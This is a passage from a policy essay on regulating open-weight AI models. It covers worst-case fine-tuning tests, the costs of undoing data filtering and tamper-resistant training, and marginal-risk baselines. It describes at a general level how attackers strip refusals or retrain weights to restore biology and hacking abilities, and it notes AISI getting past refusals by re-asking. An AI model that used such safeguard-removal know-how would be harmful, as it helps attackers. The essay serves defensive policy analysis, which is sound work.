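Even if a law is mainly aimed at the risk from novices, regulators need to test more than what a novice could do to the model, because a novice can download a version that someone else has modified. Suppose a team spends $1 million modifying a model and posts the result, and 10,000 people download it. The modification has cost $100 per user, and none of the users needed to know how it was done. A regulator should therefore base the attacker's budget on the most capable group likely to publish its modified version. A government's weapons programme could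 spend far more, but it would have good reason to keep its version secret.

The group that publishes an altered model may also mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains an open-weight model and releases the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's study excluded this case, which is understandable for a project with a deadline, but a law should cover it, because a company with a legitimate product can afford specialist staff and data that few criminals have. Who should be responsible for the altered copy is a separate question from whether the original developer should have tested for such retraining.

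Someone who downloads a modified model benefits from the skill of whoever modified it, but may still lack other things an attack requires, such as laboratory experience and the ability to notice when an answer is wrong. The most realistic test would therefore have experts modify the model and beginners then try to complete a task with it, as in Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4. Using experts for both jobs might overstate the help a beginner would get, and using beginners for both would probably understate it.

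### What a repeatable test has to specify

Two laboratories can test the same weights and reach different verdicts if they assume different attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, while some described no attacker at all. Magic, which develops AI for programming, was among the most specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such description.

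Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and that they do so before the test begins. A legal test would also need rules on data, tools and scoring. The gpt-oss study shows how much would be left to fill in:

| Item | In the gpt-oss study | What a rule would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | OpenAI's own researchers and training methods | Which group of attackers the testers must match |
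| Computing budget | Seven figures in dollars | An exact sum, and how often to revise it |
| Data | Public, internal and artificial sets | Whether testers may restore material filtered out of training |
| Tools | Web browser and command line | Whether testers must add the best available agent software |
| Time | No limit given for the attacker | Weeks of work, and attempts allowed at each task |
| Pass mark | Internal and unpublished | A published score, set before testing |

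The number of attempts alone can determine a test's result. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A criminal searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, because nobody would notice the failures. Someone breaking into a live network probably could not. A rule would need a different limit on attempts for each of these attacks.

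A fixed dollar budget also buys more training as computing prices fall. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a quarter of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. If the price halved, the same money would buy twice as much further training of the same published weights. A pass therefore applies only to the methods and prices of a particular year. Since nobody can recall the model when methods improve or prices fall, the regulator should include a safety margin in the pass mark.

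Scores are also noisy, and some margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several points wide. The rule should specify how many times to run a test and what happens when the margin includes the pass mark. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not adjust them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests they show any changes to the public or outside reviewers before the evaluation starts.

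Open weights make it easier to check a test result, because a university or a regulator in another country can download the same files. But to repeat the test, they would also need the data and procedure used to modify the model, and a full account of those would help attackers. OpenAI published only a general description and did not release the altered weights. A regulator could publish the attacker's assumed budget and the pass mark, and share the rest only with approved laboratories.

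### Whether the rule would cover every model

Critics of worst-case testing can argue that it has no natural limit. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A law that regulates models by what they could become seems to cover every model, so a university publishing a small translation model would need the same permission as a leading laboratory.

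The argument is right about a rule with no budget. Let *C(w, B)* be the highest score that an attacker can reach on a dangerous task by starting from weights *w* and spending budget *B*. A worst-case rule covers the model if

*C(w, B) ≥ L*

where *L* is the danger line. With an unlimited *B*, the attacker could throw the published weights away and train a dangerous model from nothing. Every model would then exceed *L*, even the cassava classifier, although its release had given the attacker no help. The rule makes sense only if *B* is too small to build such a model from scratch, which is the assumption that Wallace and colleagues made.

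With a fixed budget, the test does distinguish between models. Removing the refusals from the smallest Llama model did not give it the knowledge of the largest. Even with a large budget and some of the best methods, OpenAI's researchers could not make gpt-oss noticeably better at hacking. Fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has much more easily than it adds new ones, though the biology results show that it can do some of both.

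More models will cross any fixed line as the field advances. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. The rule would then cover many models because many would be dangerous, so its breadth would not be a flaw in the definition. But the cost of testing would become a serious problem, since few small laboratories could pay for a study like OpenAI's.

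Regulators could keep the cost down by testing in two stages. Testers would first remove the model's refusals and run standard tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. This is fairly cheap, and the software from Dombrowski and colleagues can do it for models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight chips. Only models that came close to the threshold would go on to the second stage, in which specialists would try to maximise the models' abilities. The first stage would need a margin for what specialists can add, which regulators could estimate from earlier studies. A translation model that knew little about viruses or hacking would need only the first stage.

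## Whether safeguards built into the weights can take a model out of scope

A developer whose model might cross a danger threshold can remove the dangerous ability before publishing the weights, or try to suppress it so that fine-tuning won't restore it. Whoever drafts the scope rule then has to decide whether such a model falls outside the rule or stays inside with lighter duties.

A worst-case rule partly settles this already. It covers a model if an attacker with budget *B* can raise the model's score to the danger line, so a safeguard that defeats this attacker takes the model out of scope without any special clause. A clause makes a difference only if it rewards the method itself, for example by exempting every model trained on filtered data or by letting its developer skip the expensive second stage of testing. That would make sense only if undoing the safeguard reliably cost more than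 *B*, where

*cost of undoing = computing + data + skilled work*

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so a developer can use software to remove documents on a hazardous subject from the training text beforehand. The published weights then contain little knowledge of that subject, and an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of just stopping the model from refusing. The model can still read, reason and learn, because it gained those general abilities from the remaining text.

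O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing two or more terms from a list of biological words, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version ran the flagged documents from the last phase of training through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

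The researchers measured the effect with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, and no better than chance on a version that did not let them compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. Attackers had undone earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, within several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, so a business adapting the model would be unlikely to do so by accident.

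Filtering out individual tokens from the training data can remove more of a subject than filtering out whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the closest subject the model was supposed to keep, but not in more distant subjects.

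A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it at run time. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding a defence that disrupts how a model processes such text helped, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. They point out that anyone who can find the right document can also read it without the model. This is less reassuring when the attacker is a novice, who may not know what to look for or understand what it means. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices and suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

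### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very much, because someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. An attacker with a budget of a million dollars, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss, could pay for 20,000 such runs.

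Data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology documents from WMDP, a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 in total to make. They infer that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and truly hazardous material might be much harder to assemble. But this difficulty protects the public only until one group succeeds and posts the retrained model.

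Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data still works as a safeguard when the attacker already has the missing data. They trained models that predict the properties of proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training set. Going from the smallest size to the largest improved the filtered models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins only 36% as much as it improved those of unfiltered models. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80 even for the largest model.

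The cost of recovery rose with model size, but it would have to rise more than ten-thousandfold to exhaust a $1 million budget. Protein models are also much narrower than chatbots, so the cost may be different for chatbots. The result still matters for regulators because developers of open biological models commonly rely on filtering as their safeguard.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that proving a model lacks knowledge of a subject does not guarantee it will relearn that subject slowly. How fast a model learns depends partly on the information it already holds and partly on how its answers shift when training adjusts the weights, so two sets of weights can give identical answers and yet learn at different speeds. The paper constructs a simple mathematical case in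 which a model holds no information about a task and still learns it in a single step.

They then retested the *Deep Ignorance* models with 293 steps of fine-tuning. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the material it was learning, and the filtered one reached 58.5%. The filtered model reached 69.3% after a preparatory change that took little compute and did not alter its answers. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, so it looked tamper-resistant even though its training data was unfiltered.

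Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once such changes are taken into account, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. On questions outside the fine-tuning material, the altered filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, with margins of error of several points, so some of the benefit may have survived. They ran each test only three times and did not repeat the original 10,000-step attack. Still, a regulator who had certified the filtered model on its recovery time would have relied on a figure that someone with few resources could change by altering the model.

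### Training a model to resist modification

A developer can instead leave the training data unchanged and train the model to be hard to change. In a typical design, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material to simulate an attack, then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack is less effective. The developer repeats this many times while training the model to keep its ordinary skills. This usually leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in the published weights and only makes it harder to reach.

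These defences have done badly when outsiders test them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its general-knowledge score. Every model scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance under the attack that worked best against it. Preliminary tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters found them just as vulnerable.

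One defence, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from 45% to about 18%, even before any attack. Some of this drop came from the model's failure to follow the required answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. One carefully tuned defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack used at most 64 steps of fine-tuning on data that was only 2% harmful, but it failed against a full-strength attack. A developer who reported only the first result could mislead a regulator without saying anything false. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but other teams have broken the best defences within several hundred steps.

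Hossain and colleagues tested defences that make a model refuse, so their results are not evidence against data filtering. Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant training might work better if it began during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) tries this by suppressing what a model learns about a subject during pretraining, to increase the fine-tuning needed to teach that subject later. The paper appeared in November 2026, so outsiders have had little time to attack the method.

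### Confining an ability to a removable part

Filtering removes knowledge that vaccine researchers and network defenders need, so a developer who also wants to sell them a full version would have to train a second model. Modular training produces both versions in one run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method that adds small blocks to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive field. The rest of the network forms a shared core. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology block both process the text. Training always adjusts the virology block but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the block. Before an open release, the developer deletes the virology block and publishes only the core and any blocks it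 chose to keep.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text, code and scientific papers. It had separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. With blocks removed, the model lost about as much ability in the missing fields as one trained on filtered data, and it did nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else. In a smaller test on children's stories, the core left after removing the blocks performed like an ordinary model trained with 94% of the compute, and the filtered model performed like one trained with 96%. Producing five versions of the model this way took no more training compute than one ordinary run, whereas filtering needed five runs.

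Modular training also worked better when the data was poorly labelled. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the filtered model performed as well in the fields it was meant to lack as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the compute. The modular model performed as well as one trained with 60%. Both figures are well above zero, partly because general language skill helps a model predict text on any subject.

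The evidence on resistance to fine-tuning is much thinner. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens from each missing field, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They call this a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data or compute. An earlier method of the same kind, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), took as many fine-tuning steps to undo as strict filtering did, but left the model with slightly worse general knowledge. The result held up against filtered models with equally poor general knowledge, so the resistance was not simply due to the model being weaker.

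Roland and colleagues found that the separation improved as they scaled from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but leading models are far larger. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a task, and did not study the effect of later training the models to follow instructions. Anthropic cited the work in its July post as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

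### Biology and hacking

Filtering should work best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is like this, since a model cannot easily work out the details of a laboratory technique from novels and news reports. O'Brien and colleagues give the same reason for why filtering suppressed scientific knowledge in their study but had failed elsewhere to prevent toxic language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge.

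Hacking relies more on general skill. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has to understand code, form a guess, test it and try again, much as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. A developer can remove attack manuals from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would ruin the model as a programming assistant. An agent that runs code can also learn from its own failed attempts, which filtering the training data can't prevent.

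The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering. Roland and colleagues suppressed cybersecurity, but they defined it as a set of research papers and left ordinary code in the core. Their result shows that a model can lose knowledge of the literature, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer break into a network. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test but left it far above its predecessor's.

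The evidence from biology is also mixed. The effects on protein models were very uneven, and one virus family accounted for most of the loss in performance, so a good average could hide a dangerous gap. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering has been less durable for narrow scientific topics than for whole fields, and that the version OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. A broad filter is likely to last longer, but it also removes more biology that is useful to doctors and researchers.

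Any credit for built-in safeguards should apply only to the danger that testers examined. A model that passes the biology test would still need the full test for hacking.

### What a regulator could require before giving credit

A developer seeking credit should state how much resistance it claims, in a form that others can prove wrong. For example, it might claim that the model still scores below the danger line after $1 million of fine-tuning on the best available virology data, and with relevant documents supplied at run time. The number of fine-tuning steps alone is not enough, because steps vary in size. One step covered about 33,000 tokens in *Deep Ignorance* and 262,000 in the protein study. Casper and colleagues note that researchers also count tokens, compute and effort, and have not settled on a standard.

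Rathi and Radford, like *DETER*, measure how much fine-tuning a protected model needs to match an unfiltered one. This works well in research, but a large model's developer may have no unfiltered version, and training one just for the test could double the cost. The comparison also does not show whether the unfiltered model was dangerous. Measuring how much fine-tuning the protected model needs to reach a fixed danger threshold avoids both problems.

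Outside testers would then need the full weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend, and the freedom to choose their own attacks, including ones the developer did not train against. They should try many settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, and check that the attacked model still works, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge of chemistry is of little use to anyone.

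Inspectors would also need to know what the developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, some in only a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest, but they are not yet practical for large training runs. For now, inspectors would have to examine the training records.

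Finally, the credit should expire after one year, or sooner if someone demonstrates a successful attack. *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, and the retest that undercut its main result came 14 months later. A one-year limit would have forced a new test before then. Expiry can stop a developer from using an old result to justify the next release and help officials identify which published models to re-examine, though it cannot recall the weights.

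A model that met these conditions could stay in scope with lighter duties, such as a shorter staged release or fewer repeat tests for minor updates. Removing it from scope entirely would be riskier, because the developer might then have no duty to retest the model or report a successful attack. The European Commission already refuses to remove a model from the systemic-risk category because of its safeguards. A developer could fairly argue that filtering is different, since a model that never learned virology lacks the ability itself on release day, but the model might still learn it afterwards from $80 of further training.

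### The case against any credit

Failed attacks show only that those attacks failed. A real attacker needs just one that works and can keep trying for years on a private copy. If testers overstate a safeguard's durability and the law relaxes its duties as a result, a developer may publish a dangerous model that the ordinary rule would have stopped. The record so far suggests that testing errors would be common and would mostly favour the developer. Giving legal credit for safeguards could also encourage developers to design ones that pass the official test and do little else, a danger that Casper and colleagues raise about weak tests in general.

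The main argument for counting safeguards in a model's favor is that developers need a reason to invest in them. Casper and colleagues accept that companies currently have little incentive to do so. But filtering the training data took less than 1% of the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, so developers may not need a large reward for it. A law could also require filtering for the subjects where it works.

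For now, the case against a separate credit is stronger. A developer who filters well would still benefit under a worst-case rule, because testers would find it harder to push the model past the danger threshold. If they still succeeded, the developer's choice of safeguard would be no reason to treat the model as harmless.

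## Measuring added risk against what is already available

A developer whose model fails a worst-case test can still argue that publishing it would change little, because attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. This is an argument about marginal risk:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it*

People who accept this formula can still disagree about a particular release because "without it" could mean that attackers have no AI at all, a search engine, the open-weight models already released, or the closed models that companies host.

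### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose that Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, wants to publish a new model. Testers strip out its refusals and ask novices to work out why a laboratory procedure failed, as a harmless stand-in for the hardest step of a biological attack. With the model, 40% of them succeed. Other groups of novices try the same task with something else:

| What the novices have instead | Success rate | Points Alder's model adds |
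|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 5% | 35 |
| Web search | 10% | 30 |
| Best existing open-weight model, refusals removed | 38% | 2 |
| Best closed model, as its developer hosts it | 12% | 28 |
| The same closed model without safeguards | 55% | −15 |

If a regulator blocks any release that adds more than 5 points over the baseline, Alder's model is blocked when the baseline is web search but allowed when the baseline is the best open-weight model.

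The closed model is an awkward baseline because it is more capable than Alder's, but attackers who run into its refusals and filters get little help from it. A baseline of 55% would overstate the help attackers can get, while 12% would understate it because some people do get past the safeguards. The right figure is between the two and depends on the attacker's skill.

Testers also need to put as much effort into testing the existing models as the new one. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. But they fine-tuned only gpt-oss for biology and hacking, not the other open-weight models they tested. An attacker could have fine-tuned those models too, so the study may have overstated the risk gpt-oss added.

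Small differences are also hard to measure. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early 2024 trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, which used the internet as its baseline. With access to GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but the trial was too small to distinguish either gain from chance.

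A trial with about 30 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the 30 points that Alder's model adds to web search. Detecting the 2 points it adds to the best open-weight model would take more than 9,000 people in each group. A regulator who treated "no significant difference" as proof of safety would approve almost every small increase in risk. Casper and colleagues still list as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

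### Marginal risk in American policy

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) based its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on marginal risk. The report drew on 332 public comments, and commenters generally supported this approach.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater from published weights than from closed models. It had to be greater from large general-purpose models than from search engines, other technologies or smaller models. And future releases had to add to what people could already do with published weights. Alder's model easily meets the first two conditions, since it adds 28 points over the hosted closed model and 30 over web search. It adds only 2 points over existing open weights, so very little of its risk would count as marginal.

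NTIA included the last condition because restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released. It also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one. That warning is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the last condition, under which the new model would add no risk.

NTIA recommended monitoring instead of restrictions, including tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. It acknowledged that, under this plan, the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability.

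California's SB 53 uses a narrower comparison. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline therefore includes textbooks and ordinary web pages but not other foundation models, so Alder could not defend its model by citing a rival's 38%.

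The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that breaks into a network on its own, even if a published manual explains how to do it. Troubleshooting is harder to classify. If a model tells a novice why a particular cell culture died, no web page contains that answer, but a developer could argue that every fact behind it is in a textbook. The statute does not define how close a match must be to count as "substantially similar." It also leaves open whether a model's answer becomes available from another source once someone posts it on a public forum, though arguably it does.

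The exclusion narrows the risks that a large developer has to assess, but it does not take a model out of the law's scope, which depends on training compute. The legislature also noted in the statute's findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the regulator compares each release with the best open-weight model already available, and Alder publishes its model. That model becomes the new baseline. A rival's next model lets 42% of novices succeed, the one after that 44%, and so on for ten releases:

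| Release | Success rate | Points added to the previous best | Points added to web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alder's) | 40% | 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 46% | 2 | 36 |
| 6 | 50% | 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 58% | 2 | 48 |

All ten models stay within the 5-point limit. A single release that raised the score from 38% to 58% would have added 20 points, four times the limit, and the regulator would have stopped it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this process to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. It concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk.

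Supporters of measuring marginal risk reply that once the ninth model is public, blocking the tenth keeps only 2 points of ability from attackers and deprives everyone else of a better model. This is true of the tenth decision alone, but a regulator who approves the tenth model under this rule would have approved the previous nine and will approve the eleventh. The rule also gives developers a reason to wait for a competitor to release first, since a model that would have failed in January can pass in June once a similar one is public.

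### Fixed baselines, caps and reviews

One remedy is to compare every release with the same fixed baseline. If the regulator allows up to 35 points more than web search, the first three models pass and the fourth, which adds 36, fails. Since web search is fixed at 10%, this rule is the same as an absolute limit of 45%.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its "High" threshold for biology by comparing the help a model gives with the help available from unlimited access to 2021 tools, before chatbots were widespread. Later models can't shift that baseline, but it becomes harder to reproduce every year because search engines now give AI-written answers and many web pages contain AI-written text. Testers may have to rely on old results or build an archive of the earlier web.

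A cumulative cap limits the total that all releases may add. With a cap of 10 points above the original 38%, the first five models use up the allowance and the regulator stops the sixth. The cap has to cover all developers together, because ten companies that each add 2 points raise the total as much as one that adds 20. Someone would have to keep a shared count, using the same test for every developer. Developers would also have a reason to publish quickly, before others used up the allowance.

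Regulators could instead allow small steps and review their total at set intervals. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. A review can account for better defences, while a fixed line stays the same until someone changes it. But if a new model appears every three months, an annual review comes after four releases and a total increase of 8 points, and it can't undo any of those releases.

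The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but a developer that publishes its weights could hardly meet it, because users can remove the safeguards. The clause may not last, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

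An absolute threshold is still the best way to decide whether a law covers a model, but comparisons with existing models can help decide how to treat the models it covers. Tse and colleagues use these comparisons to decide how much scrutiny a model gets. Models that exceed the closed frontier get the most testing, outside audits and monitoring, models that match it get standard tests, and those well below it get simpler ones. This saves effort, but it could fail in Alder's scenario. If the best closed models reached 90%, an open-weight model at 58% would get only the simpler tests, even though it would be very useful to a novice.

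### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the kind of measurement that NTIA had recommended. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack ability. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

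AISI measured the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

The broader test had 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. They ranged from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to ones for experts with more than ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

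In the other test, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. Attacking one of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

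Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

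The estimate covers only cyberattacks, not biology. Even for cyberattacks, a lag in months does not show how large the difference in ability is. A five-month lag means a gap of 10 points on a test if closed models gain 2 points a month, but 40 points if they gain 8. This matters because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them.

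Later evidence is consistent with a narrow but uneven gap between open and closed models. AISI and its American counterpart jointly ran preliminary cyber evaluations of Kimi K3. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models. Raschka's more recent estimate of a gap of about three months comes from a general index, so it does not show that the gap in hacking ability has shrunk by the same amount.

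AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" for the same reason. But defenders may not be able to use all of that time. Suppose an open model matches a closed one after five months. A hospital that waits two months for access to the closed model and then needs four months to find, test and install patches is a month too late. Attackers may also gain access sooner, by stealing the weights or getting past a host's safeguards.

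### Who gains from withholding a model

The effect of a release depends on how quickly particular groups of people could otherwise get something equivalent, which a lag between two models doesn't measure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this question with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for substitutes by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include software maintainers and small organisations.

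For each group, the rate λ is how quickly its members find an adequate substitute if the developer withholds the model, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to the group, publishing it gives the group an expected gain at that date of

*gain = q × e^(−λt)*

Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Releasing the model adds little to what a group can do if that group would probably have had a substitute by the time of release.

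This is why two equally capable models can call for different decisions. Take two models that are each worth 1 to both groups, and look one year ahead, using pairs of rates from Commey's examples:

| | Attackers' average wait | Attackers' gain | Defenders' average wait | Defenders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Model B | 5 years | 0.82 | 8 months | 0.22 |

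Both models would get the same score on a capability test. Publishing Model A helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, who would soon have had an equivalent anyway. Publishing Model B helps those attackers almost four times as much as it helps defenders. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value of either model, which counts against publishing each of them.

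Whether defenders can use a model also matters. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening its hosted version, but recommends running them on at least 64 specialised chips. A state agency could do that, but a small water company could not. Publishing an equally capable model that ran on one machine would help a larger number of both defenders and opportunistic attackers.

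Commey compares four release policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost none. For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits of access over time, then subtracts the harm from attacks and a one-off loss for risks that arise because nobody can recall the weights. In a simplified version that compares publication with controlled access, publication becomes the better choice once sophisticated attackers find substitutes fast enough. But if opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is severe, controlled access is better no matter how fast those attackers find substitutes.

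Commey then compared all four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. These figures are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey used a wider range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% with a narrower one. Publication with safeguards did well because safeguards deter some casual misuse, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them.

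The model also shows how little a short head start may achieve. If defenders put their protections in place at a rate μ and get access τ years before publication, the chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers have the model or a substitute is

*μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

where λ is the rate for sophisticated attackers. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders take 4.8 months on average and attackers find a substitute in 1.05 years. A head start of one month then succeeds about 18% of the time, and one of five months about 55%.

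Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how many people attack only because an AI model is public. It also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, although a single leak could supply everyone at once. The value placed on a catastrophe is an input, so people who disagree about how bad one would be can't use the model to settle their disagreement. It works better as a list of things to find out before a release than as a legal test, because developers could not calculate these quantities from information they normally have.

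*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread anyway and the risks would grow. This is a good argument about abilities that foreign open-weight models already have, because an American ban would not delay anyone willing to download those models. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a new dangerous ability, because no foreign substitute exists yet.

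### Software and biology

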